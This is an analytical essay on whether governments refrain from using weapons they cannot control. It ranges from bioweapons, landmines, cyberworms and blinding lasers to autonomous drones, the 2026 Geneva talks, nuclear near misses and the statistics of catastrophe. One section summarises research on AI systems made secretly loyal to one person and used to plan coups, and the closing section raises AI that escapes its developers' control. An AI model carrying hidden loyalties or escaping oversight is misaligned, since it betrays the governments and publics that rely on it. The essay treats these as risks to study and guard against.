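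Four months after the China article, Cross reached a calmer conclusion with Carus. They see little reason to believe that new science will start a biological arms race, because biology has advanced enormously in recent decades and the number of known state programmes has not risen with it. They reject the assumption that governments adopt a weapon because they can make it. They also think COVID-19 has probably made a deliberate pandemic even less attractive, since every government saw how a virus crossed borders and damaged economies.

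The two articles disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because neither pair of authors expects a state to release a pandemic pathogen. Cross and Carus think sabotage, assassination and attacks on crops or infrastructure are more likely, and would be useful because they are hard to trace. Mauroni and Cross expect limited use in support of ordinary forces, against equipment as well as people. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants measures under the convention to cover threats to agriculture and military materiel. Such attacks could do a lot of damage with little risk to the attacker's own population.

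Better control alone would not make biological weapons attractive. In the 1960s the United States had agents that would not spread from person to person, and it discarded them because it did not need them. A new agent would also have to work quickly and predictably, and do something that a missile or cyberattack could not do more easily. If scientists developed such an agent, governments might use biological weapons more often, but an agent that infected only its intended victims would also be much less likely to cause a pandemic.

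## Are weapons that can be aimed always used, and would AI-guided weapons be?

Leaders usually use weapons they can aim, but they have given up some of these and use several others they can barely control. So control is a rather poor guide to which weapons armies will use. Armies and militias have killed hundreds of thousands of people with firebombs, guns and machetes, so avoiding nuclear, biological and chemical weapons does not prevent mass killing. Armies have already begun to use AI-guided weapons, which are useful to them and put their leaders in little danger.

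### Four combinations

If leaders always used weapons they could control and avoided the rest, two of the four boxes in this table would be empty. "Hard to control" covers weapons whose users cannot choose the victims, or whose effects may spread back to the users.

| | Used in war or sabotage | No confirmed use |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Guided bombs, armed drones, the Stuxnet worm | Blinding lasers, neutron bombs |
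| Hard to control | Landmines, cluster munitions, the NotPetya worm | Soviet smallpox weapons |

Guided bombs fit the argument well. About 8 per cent of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War were guided, compared with about two-thirds in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Armed drones also fit. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 430 American drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, which killed roughly 2,500 to 4,000 people, including several hundred civilians. The United States was not at war with Pakistan, and it is hard to imagine a president sending ordinary bombers there for fourteen years.

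Stuxnet was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and most attribute it to the United States and Israel. It infected about 100,000 computers around the world but did damage only when it found the equipment that ran Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably wrecked about a thousand of those centrifuges.

Guided bombs are easier to control than unguided ones, but they are also more effective, because a few aircraft can do what once took hundreds. It is therefore hard to tell whether leaders care about control or about usefulness. Gas raises the same problem, since it is hard to control but also achieves little against protected troops. If control determines use, there should be no weapons that can be aimed but go unused, or that cannot be aimed but are used, so any such cases are more informative.

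### Mines, cluster bombs and a runaway worm

A landmine can explode under a soldier or a farmer, even decades after the war. It can also kill the troops who laid it. In 1967 Australian forces in Vietnam laid more than 20,000 mines to keep the Viet Cong away from villages in Phuoc Tuy province. The Viet Cong dug up thousands and planted them in the Australians' path. According to the historian Greg Lockhart, these mines killed more than 50 Australian soldiers. Cluster munitions scatter bomblets over a wide area, and those that fail to explode remain dangerous, much like landmines.

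Most countries have joined the treaties banning mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), but the largest military powers never did. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty because they feared a Russian invasion. Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. The five countries would lay the mines on their own soil, putting their own citizens at risk for years.

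So governments will accept considerable danger to their own people when they think a weapon is worth it. The argument is stronger if it is only about danger to leaders, since a minefield in a border forest does not threaten them.

The NotPetya worm is a clear recent example of a weapon that backfired. In June 2017 hackers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread by itself through company networks and soon reached computers outside Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. A White House estimate put the total damage at about $10 billion.

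The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the worm, and Russia denies responsibility. If the accusation is right, Russia's worm also hit Russian companies. The state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz both reported attacks, though Rosneft said its oil production continued.

There is little sign that this deterred anyone. Hours before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that the Ukrainian military and others used. Western governments again blamed Russia for the attack, which also cut off remote control of about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. But neither incident is a strong test of the argument, since the harm that reached Russia in 2017 was mostly financial and did not threaten the people who presumably gave the order.

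### Blinding lasers

A laser can blind one soldier from far away without harming anyone nearby, which makes it about as controllable as a weapon can be. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was marketing a blinding laser, and the US Army was developing one that mounted on a rifle. That October, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects, agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness.

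Campaigners won largely by describing what it is like to be blind for life. A moral objection therefore seems to have mattered, one unrelated to indiscriminate effects or danger to the user. The case also contradicts the idea that leaders always use weapons they can aim.

But armies gave up very little under the ban. They could still shoot a soldier they were forbidden to blind, and they could still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily and damage enemy sensors. Devereaux's suspicion that governments mostly ban weapons they don't need fits this case well, but it doesn't explain why they bothered to ban a weapon that hardly anyone had.

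### Smaller nuclear weapons

Debates about small nuclear weapons have often centered on the claim that leaders use weapons they can control. The neutron bomb was a warhead of about one kiloton that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast than other nuclear warheads. American planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews in West Germany without flattening the surrounding towns.

Supporters said this made the weapon a better deterrent, because Soviet leaders would find it easier to believe that NATO would use it. Critics agreed that NATO would be readier to use it, and objected to it for that reason. They also objected that it killed people but spared buildings. The West German politician Egon Bahr called it a perversion of thought. President Carter postponed production in 1978. President Reagan ordered production to go ahead in 1981, but the United States kept the warheads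 at home and later dismantled them.

The same dispute returned in 2018, when the Trump administration decided to put a warhead of roughly five kilotons on some submarine missiles. Officials worried that Russia might use a small nuclear weapon, expecting the United States to be too afraid of a wider war to answer with a large one. Opponents replied that a small warhead would tempt presidents to start a nuclear war they believed they could limit. They added that Russian radar operators could not tell which warhead an incoming missile carried.

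So far nobody has used these weapons. From 1961 to 1971, the US Army had the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that a few soldiers could fire from a tripod, with an explosive power of about 20 tons of TNT. The army never fired one in combat, although it had them for much of the Vietnam War. One possible explanation is that a commander could control the size of the blast but not how the Soviet Union or China would respond. Another is a taboo on all nuclear weapons. Making a nuclear weapon smaller has not been enough to get it used, but the critics are right that each new type gives a president one more option in a crisis.

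### Killing on a large scale with ordinary weapons

On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American B-29 bombers dropped about 1,665 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo. The fires burned around 41 square kilometres of the city and left more than a million people homeless. Their commander, Curtis LeMay, had switched to firebombing partly because earlier high-altitude raids on individual factories had mostly missed.

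In Rwanda in 1994, the government, its army and allied militias organised the murder of the Tutsi minority. Soldiers used guns and grenades, especially on crowds sheltering in churches, but many of the killers had only machetes and clubs.

The table compares both with Hiroshima. The range for Tokyo runs from the police count to a common later estimate. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated the number of killers in Rwanda.

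| Attack | Time taken | Deaths | People who carried it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, March 1945 | One night | 84,000–100,000 | About 3,000 airmen |
| Hiroshima, August 1945 | One bomb | About 140,000 by the end of the year | A crew of 12 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | About 100 days | 500,000–800,000 | 175,000–210,000 |

The Tokyo raid probably killed more people than the nuclear bomb on Nagasaki, and it used a weapon that posed no danger to American cities. Mass killing is therefore possible without nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A full nuclear war would still be far worse. In a chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke cite an estimate that the American war plan of 1962 would have killed 285 million people in the target countries alone.

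Rwanda is also a hard case for the claim that personal danger restrains leaders. The government was already facing a rebel army when the killing began, and it lost the war in July. Its prime minister, Jean Kambanda, later received a life sentence. The prospect of punishment may not deter leaders who think they are about to lose everything.

AI could change the last column most. On these estimates, each killer in Rwanda murdered about two to five people on average, so the organisers needed an enormous number of willing participants.

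### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has campaigned for years against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that they will become weapons of mass destruction because nobody has to supervise each one. An attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people can buy ten times as many weapons without recruiting ten times as many soldiers.

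He thinks such weapons would suit an attacker better than nuclear weapons or carpet bombing. They would leave buildings and factories intact, and produce no fallout that could drift back to the attacker's own country. They could pick out particular victims, such as men of military age or members of an ethnic or religious group whom a camera could recognise. Attacks could also grow gradually from a hundred deaths to a hundred thousand, so the attacker would have no obvious threshold to cross.

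In Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?*, Russell also calls a system that can find and kill a person "a graduate-student project", much simpler than a self-driving car.

If he is right, these weapons would be controllable and deadly on a large scale, and leaders would have fewer reasons to hold back than with any weapon that states have restricted. But the threat of retaliation would remain. A nuclear power that lost 100,000 people to a swarm of drones would probably be just as willing to retaliate even if the drones had spared its buildings. The people in most danger would be the same as the usual victims of gas, those who cannot hit back, including minorities inside the attacker's own country.

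Russell's argument also assumes that the weapons would attack the people their users intended. Zachary Kallenborn told Scientific American that AI weapons can home in on a powerful radar signal fairly safely, because no child carries a military radar, but that recognising targets with a camera is much more error-prone. In 2007 the British military hurriedly redesigned its autonomous Brimstone missile for Afghanistan because it feared the missile might mistake a school bus for a truck full of insurgents.

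The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. Some definitions of autonomous weapons include landmines. A poorly made AI weapon might therefore belong beside landmines in the table, while an accurate one would go beside guided bombs. Armies have used both landmines and guided bombs heavily, so errors alone are unlikely to stop them from using AI weapons.

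### Would a swarm be worth the money?

Maas and her co-authors doubt that drone swarms will soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. They start from a calculation by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns against these weapons. He assumes that small drones cost $100 each and that half of them kill someone. Killing 100,000 people would then take 200,000 drones, at a cost of $20 million. He doubles this to $40 million to allow for delivery.

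That is roughly the price of one nuclear missile. An American Minuteman III with three warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for a single North Korean warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms are probably somewhat less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction. They also doubt that industry could make enough of them. In 2019, the world's armed forces were forecast to buy only about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following ten years.

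The war in Ukraine has made that forecast obsolete. Ukraine says it produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, most of them small and cheap. Under Aguirre's assumptions, an attacker would need slightly fewer than that to kill a million people.

But his assumptions favour the attacker. Small attack drones in Ukraine cost about $500. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of the Ukrainian ones failed to reach their targets. At that price and failure rate, and with the same doubling for delivery, 100,000 deaths would cost $250 million to $500 million. Civilians in a city without jammers or nets would be easier to hit than soldiers, but many would be indoors.

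Delivery may be the larger obstacle. Most of these drones fly only 10 or 20 kilometres, so someone has to bring them close to the target. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia on trucks and attacked several air bases with them. Ukrainian officials said the planning took about a year and a half. The attack Aguirre describes would need about 1,700 times as many drones, and hiding preparations on that scale would be extremely hard. A state attacking people in territory it already controlled would not have this problem.

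The cost comparison with other weapons also proves less than it seems to. Maas and her co-authors cite a 1969 United Nations study, which estimated that civilian casualties costing an attacker $1 to inflict with biological weapons would cost about $600 with chemical weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons and $2,000 with conventional weapons. If cost alone decided which weapons governments chose, they would have favored biological weapons over the other three. A government might well pay more for a weapon it dares to use than for a cheaper one it is afraid to use, so governments could choose swarms even if they are poor value for money.

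### What the drones do now

Jamming is the main reason armies want autonomy. A drone that needs a pilot becomes useless when the enemy blocks the radio signal, but one that can find its own target keeps going. Until recently, the usual compromise in Ukraine was that a person chose the target and software steered the drone over the last stretch.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a neighbouring building and killed three people. The New York Times reported in August that operators had apparently sent the drone to the area and let its software choose the target. Ukraine has documented these as the first civilian deaths from such a system, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

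The evidence came mostly from wreckage. Investigators found no antennas for remote control on these drones, but that alone did not prove that AI guided them, since a drone can also follow a route programmed in advance. They then read images and code from an unencrypted computer module and concluded that its makers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The module was an ordinary Nvidia product that costs a few hundred dollars. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said the attack would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up.

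In this attack, Russian forces appear to have aimed a single drone at fuel tanks in a city, and it missed. That is far from Russell's selective swarm. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, the American military analyst Rob Lee says Russia is also using AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and wants to build AI into many more in 2027, but that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Bondar also says autonomous drones fall short of their promise, in Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. But Russia is evidently willing to use the technology before it works well.

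### The Geneva conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. They held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Beforehand, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control.

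Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Ukraine has some of the strongest reasons to want these weapons, but it was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua.

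CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that the members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. This is a small step forward from the previous mandate, which was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to a document from UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office. The group of government experts will now develop the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

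The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that directly target people. The first ban would cover weapons that users cannot control. The second would apply even to a weapon that worked perfectly, much as the ban on blinding lasers does.

The same convention banned blinding lasers in 1995, despite its consensus rule. Autonomous drones are probably harder to ban because several major armies now think they need them, whereas none needed blinding lasers. Supporters of a ban could negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention, as was done for mines and cluster munitions, but the countries most likely to use the weapons would probably not join.

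Enforcement would also be difficult. Kallenborn points out that a government could remove the code that lets a weapon attack without permission, then put it back after the inspectors leave. He suggests instead inspecting weapons that have crashed or been captured, which is how the Ukrainians learned about the Zaporizhzhia drone.

There is more agreement about nuclear weapons. Russell says that even the United States and China, which generally oppose controls on autonomous weapons, have indicated that AI should play no part in a decision to launch nuclear weapons. Russia's position is less clear. Leaders seem more willing to rule out automation where a mistake could lead to their own destruction.

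### Leaders who need fewer people

A ruler who orders a massacre needs people to carry it out, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of the KGB's Alpha unit would not storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people at the very least.

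In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI could weaken this restraint. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace them. An army of machines built to obey one leader would have no officers who could refuse orders, and software could replace the officials who collect taxes, watch for dissent and run the ministries.

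The report describes two further dangers. Someone who helps develop an AI system could make it secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve the government or the army. A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons. The report recommends that developers build AI systems to obey the law rather than one person, that independent auditors check them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole control of the most capable systems.

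AI-guided weapons that do exactly what their owner wants pose a different danger from an AI system that escapes control. They remove the risk that soldiers will mutiny, a restraint that, unlike deterrence, also protects people who have no weapons. A government planning to kill part of its own population doesn't fear that other countries will fire missiles in response, but if it relies on soldiers, it does have to worry about mutiny.

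The need for people to agree to an order was never a very strong restraint. In Rwanda, the organisers of the genocide found around 200,000 people who would take part. Machines would not make a ruler fully independent of other people either, since people would still have to supply the electricity, repair the drones and write the software, at least until AI could do that as well. Present technology is far from replacing an army, although Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line because soldiers are scarce. Governments that automate for this reason may not be planning a coup, but they would end up with forces that need fewer people to agree to an order.

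### Better defences

AI could also reduce the danger leaders face from their enemies by weakening those enemies' ability to retaliate. It might help an attacker find submarines and mobile missile launchers by searching large amounts of sensor data, or help interceptors hit the missiles that survive the attack. Maas and colleagues think the combination of AI and nuclear weapons is much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms are.

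A defence against a large arsenal would have to be almost perfect. If 500 warheads survived a first strike and interceptors stopped 95 per cent of them, 25 would still land. If each were a one-megaton warhead and hit a major city, more than six million people would die immediately, based on Harold Brown's estimate of a quarter of a million deaths per warhead. If the enemy had only 20 warheads left, the same defence would let through one on average. Better defences would therefore free leaders to threaten small nuclear powers long before it was safe to attack Russia or the United States.

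Enemies would respond to new missile defences. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Putin presented in 2018 as ways around American missile defences. A country that expected to lose its ability to retaliate might also be tempted to attack before the defences were ready.

A defence against drones would be less troubling than missile defence, since it would protect civilians from the attacks Russell fears without protecting anyone from nuclear retaliation. An untested missile defence that worked in simulations could persuade a president that the country would survive a nuclear war, even though only such a war could fully test the system.

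## How much can eighty years without a catastrophe prove?

The 81 years since Nagasaki are good evidence against a very high yearly risk of nuclear use, but weak evidence that the risk is very low. If the risk had been one in ten every year, the chance of no nuclear attack in that time would have been about one in 5,000. But the same record would be fairly unsurprising whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a hundred. Over the next century, the lower of those risks would mean about a 10% chance of a nuclear attack, and the higher about 63%.

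### What the numbers rule out

If a nuclear attack has the same chance p of happening each year, and what happens in one year has no effect on the next, the chance of 81 years without an attack is (1 − p)^81.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without use | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

A clean record is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent as it is if the risk is 1 per cent. Someone who initially thought these two risks equally plausible should now be about 68 per cent confident in the lower one. The record is stronger evidence against a yearly risk of 3 per cent, but it doesn't rule that out, because there would still have been an 8 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

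Statisticians have two common ways to reduce such a record to one number. The 95 per cent upper bound is the yearly risk at which the chance of 81 years without an attack falls to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − p)^81 = 0.05 gives about 3.6 per cent. Laplace's rule gives a best guess by adding one imaginary year with an attack and one without, so the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent. The rule assumes that every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent was equally plausible at the start. Few people would assume that about nuclear war, so the estimate may well be too high.

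More peaceful years would lower these numbers only slowly. Bringing the upper bound down to 0.1 per cent would take almost 3,000 years without an attack.

The result also depends on when the count starts. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, point out that if the Second World War counts, there had been one nuclear war in 72 years. They give several reasons not to project that rate forward, including that the United States invented the bomb midway through the war and that nobody could retaliate with one. These are good reasons to leave 1945 out, but they rest on a theory about why leaders hold back, so a count that excludes 1945 cannot independently test that theory.

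### Good years and bad years

The risk varies from year to year. Stigler (2016) recounts in *The Danger of False Peril* that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the chance of war with the Soviet Union "between one in three and even". If the lower figure was right, and the war would have become nuclear, the crisis carried about the same risk of nuclear war as forty years at 1 per cent a year. Stigler asks, however, how serious the threat really was.

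Forecasters also thought the risk rose sharply in the autumn of 2022, after Putin's threats over Ukraine. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects some of their estimates. In early October the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16 per cent chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within twelve months. In mid-November another group, Good Judgment, gave 5 per cent. The lower figure may reflect Russia's retreat from Kherson without using a nuclear weapon, or the two groups may have disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* uses history, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate the chance of such an exchange at about 0.38 per cent a year.

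If the risk varies from year to year, the upper bound of 3.6 per cent still holds for the average annual risk since 1945. But that average is a poor guide to next year, when the risk might be closer to its level in 1962 or in 1992.

The years are not independent either, because what happens in one can change the risk in later ones. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link after the Cuban missile crisis, so surviving that crisis may have made later ones safer. In T. V. Paul's account, every year without a nuclear attack strengthens the tradition of non-use. But success could also make leaders careless. *The unbearable lightness of luck* warns that overconfidence that nuclear weapons can be controlled is itself a danger.

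A related mistake is to treat a guess about the yearly risk as a known fact. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two ways of extending a forecast of 5 per cent a year. The chance of nuclear war within a century is 99.4 per cent if the forecaster never revises that number, and 83 per cent if the forecaster lowers it as peaceful years go by. With more realistic inputs, the figures are 76 and 57 per cent. So simple multiplication exaggerates the danger when the yearly risk is uncertain, though a 57 per cent chance of war is still high.

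Wars in general provide a larger sample. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests whether the "long peace" after 1945 could be due to chance. It simulates two centuries of wars, assuming that their frequency and typical size never changed. Most of the simulated histories contain a lull at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. In this model, the chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

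*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) gives slightly more reason for hope. It also finds little evidence of a decline when it counts deaths alone, and the estimated probability of one never exceeds 37 per cent. When it adjusts for world population growth, the probability exceeds 66 per cent for a broad range of war sizes. An individual's chance of dying in a great war may therefore have fallen, even if such wars could still be as large as before.

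### The submarine and the satellite

A record without nuclear war could include many near misses. Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), in *Too Close for Comfort*, describe 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 and conclude that the world has been lucky. They emphasise individuals who prevented disaster by using their own judgment, often against protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the Brink”—Really?*, disagrees and rates the incidents from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, thinks there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

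On 27 October 1962, at the height of that crisis, American ships dropped small charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to an account published in 2002, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. A 2007 account also says Arkhipov calmed the captain, but that the submarine never came close to firing. Baum and colleagues use the case to show how ambiguous such evidence is.

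If the 2002 account is right, the outcome owed something to a safeguard, the requirement that other officers consent, and something to luck. Arkhipov was chief of staff of the whole submarine group, and AFP's *Nuclear belligerence* (2022) reports that the group had sent four submarines with nuclear torpedoes. He could have been on any of the other three. If the later account is right, the incident mostly shows a frightened captain regaining his composure. In either case, nobody knows whether a torpedo fired at an American ship would have led to all-out war.

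The other famous case occurred on the night of 25 September 1983, when Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre and the satellite system showed five American missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right, as the satellites had registered reflected sunlight as missile launches. The nuclear security expert Bruce Blair, quoted in Nautilus, called the incident the closest the world has come to accidental nuclear war.

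The dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. Baum and colleagues describe the American procedure, in which an alarm has to pass through three conferences before a launch, and the president is briefed in the last one. They say experts believe Russia's procedure is similar. Petrov's superiors could also have waited for ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. But they would have had only minutes, at a time when they were primed to expect an attack. Petrov's decision was lucky, but it may not have been the last safeguard.

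The safeguards worked more clearly on 9 November 1979, when a training tape made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. Officers could check the satellites and radars directly instead of relying on one person's hunch. They found no missiles and ended the alarm within minutes.

Personal judgment mattered more in November 1962. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code to warn of an imminent Soviet attack. Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) says that he was to call twice, one minute apart, and blow three short breaths each time. The calls came after the Soviets had arrested him. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, decided not to pass on the warning. Even if he had, the British and American governments might well not have acted on it.

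### Can anyone count near misses?

Lists of near misses vary widely. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, one of which is the nuclear war of 1945, and decline to say how close the others came to nuclear war. Andrew Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, counts 12 cases in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and 13 close calls involving accidental or unauthorised use. He points out that the people involved have reasons to hide near misses, and occasionally to exaggerate them. Some operators may never have realised how close they came.

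A long list of incidents that did not lead to nuclear war could mean that the world has been very lucky or that its safeguards are very good. If there were 59 such incidents, all equally dangerous, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of war is about 5 per cent per incident. For the 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort*, it is about 21 per cent. These figures cannot distinguish luck from good safeguards, because they contain no information about how close any incident came to war.

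To get further, researchers have to estimate the chance of each step towards war. Martin Hellman's 2008 model, which Baum and colleagues explain, multiplies four numbers:

1. the yearly rate of events that could start a crisis like the Cuban one (0.06)
2. the chance that such an event becomes a crisis (0.33)
3. the chance that the crisis leads to a nuclear attack (0.1 to 0.5)
4. the chance that the attack becomes a full-scale war (0.1 to 0.5)

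Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent. The top of the range is 25 times the bottom, and all the difference comes from steps 3 and 4, for which there is no historical record. Baum and colleagues add that even the estimates for steps 1 and 2 rest on only three starting events.

Spencer Graves, who proposes a similar method, reports that a critic called it "rank speculation". He replied that people who refuse to speculate behave as if the probability were negligible. His reply is a fair answer to people who ignore the risk, but it does not make the guesses more accurate. The model is more useful for showing where governments could intervene, for instance by making crises rarer or giving leaders more time to check a warning.

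### If nobody were left to keep the record

Survivorship bias is the error of treating those who survived a danger as typical of everyone who faced it. Extinction is the extreme case because no one would be left to record it. Every historical record will therefore show that humanity survived.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes people underestimate the most destructive risks. Their example is a supervolcano. Suppose 1,000 planets like Earth each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption, and each population has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the other 500. That leaves 550 planets where someone can study the past, and only 50 of them, or one in 11, have had an eruption. Using that rate, the people on those 550 planets would estimate the risk at about 9 per cent, which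 is too low by a factor of 5.5.

If P is the chance of a catastrophe and Q the chance of surviving it, the true risk is (1 − P + PQ)/Q times the risk survivors would estimate from their history. When survival is certain, this factor is 1, so there is no bias. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the bias grows without limit. The paper therefore concludes that people should have no confidence in historical estimates of events that would certainly kill everyone. It is mainly about natural dangers, such as asteroids and eruptions, for which scientists rely on a very long geological record.

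Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The survivors in the example underestimate the risk only because the calculation assumes from the start that it is 50 per cent. Real people do not know the risk, and life's long survival is evidence that deadly catastrophes are rare. Thomas argues that this evidence cancels the bias, so the observed frequency over a long period is a reliable guide to the risk.

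To show why, Thomas imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. If she saw that life here had survived for a very long time, she would reasonably conclude that deadly eruptions were rare. A person on Earth who knows the same facts should agree with her, because knowing which of the two observers you are gives you no evidence about volcanoes.

Thomas also compares two studies of diet. A researcher who seeks out people aged 100 learns little from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. A researcher who picked the same people at random when they were young, and then saw them all reach 100, would learn a lot. Thomas thinks the historical record is more like the second study.

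This disagreement affects estimates of the risk of natural extinction. Humans have survived for about 200,000 years. Taken at face value, that is about a million times more likely if the yearly risk is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried in 2019 that this comparison might be misleading. If humans needed most of that time to become able to study their past, anyone who did so would find a long history of survival, however dangerous the world was. Thomas replies that reaching that stage is also evidence of a low risk, and that counting this evidence restores the original estimate.

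Thomas's argument seems stronger, although it depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when an event affects how many observers exist. Even if it is right, it only allows people to take the record at face value, which for nuclear weapons still means 81 years and an upper bound of 3.6 per cent.

The anthropic shadow matters much less for most nuclear wars. If the United States had used a few nuclear bombs in Korea, or Russia had used one in Ukraine, billions of people would have been alive to record it. Even Harold Brown's highest estimates to Congress for a massive exchange, about 264 million American and Soviet deaths, were roughly 6 per cent of the world's population in 1980. Famine afterwards could have killed many more. But the bias in the formula is at most 1/Q, where Q is humanity's chance of surviving, so for a war with a 90 per cent chance of survival, the true risk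 is at most 11 per cent higher than an estimate based on the record. The absence of smaller nuclear wars is therefore evidence that needs almost no correction.

### Three weapons are a small sample

In the broader argument, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons count as three examples of successful restraint. Even if all three were complete successes, they would be weak evidence about a fourth technology. By the same 95 per cent standard, the underlying success rate could be as low as 37 per cent, in which case restraint would usually fail.

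Limits on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons have not completely succeeded, since several governments have used gas. The three cases are also not independent, so they may amount to fewer than three separate examples. The Geneva Protocol covered both gas and germs, the United States gave up biological weapons partly because it had nuclear ones, and the same few governments made many of the important decisions.

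The choice of examples is also biased. People looking for cases of restraint think of these weapons partly because they are famous for it. Legro compared gas, submarine warfare and city bombing, all of which governments had tried to restrict, and found that restraint held in only one of the three. A fairer sample would consist of weapons that people feared when they were new, regardless of what happened later, and would include bombers and submarines as well as nerve gas.

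Restraint on these three weapons also came after governments had used them. Governments restricted blinding lasers before using them in war, but those lasers could never have caused a catastrophe. With weapons that could, governments mostly held back after seeing the effects, so this history is poor evidence that they would hold back from a danger nobody had yet experienced.

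## Would governments hold back from building AI that could escape their control?

Governments would probably hold back from building an AI system if they knew it would escape control, because their own leaders would be in danger along with everyone else. But nobody can tell them whether a particular system would escape, and many governments expect large benefits from more capable AI. The superpowers never used nuclear weapons on each other, but they did build tens of thousands of them. Their restraint is weak evidence that governments would hold back with AI, because just building and running a system that might escape control is dangerous.

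### A danger that every leader shares

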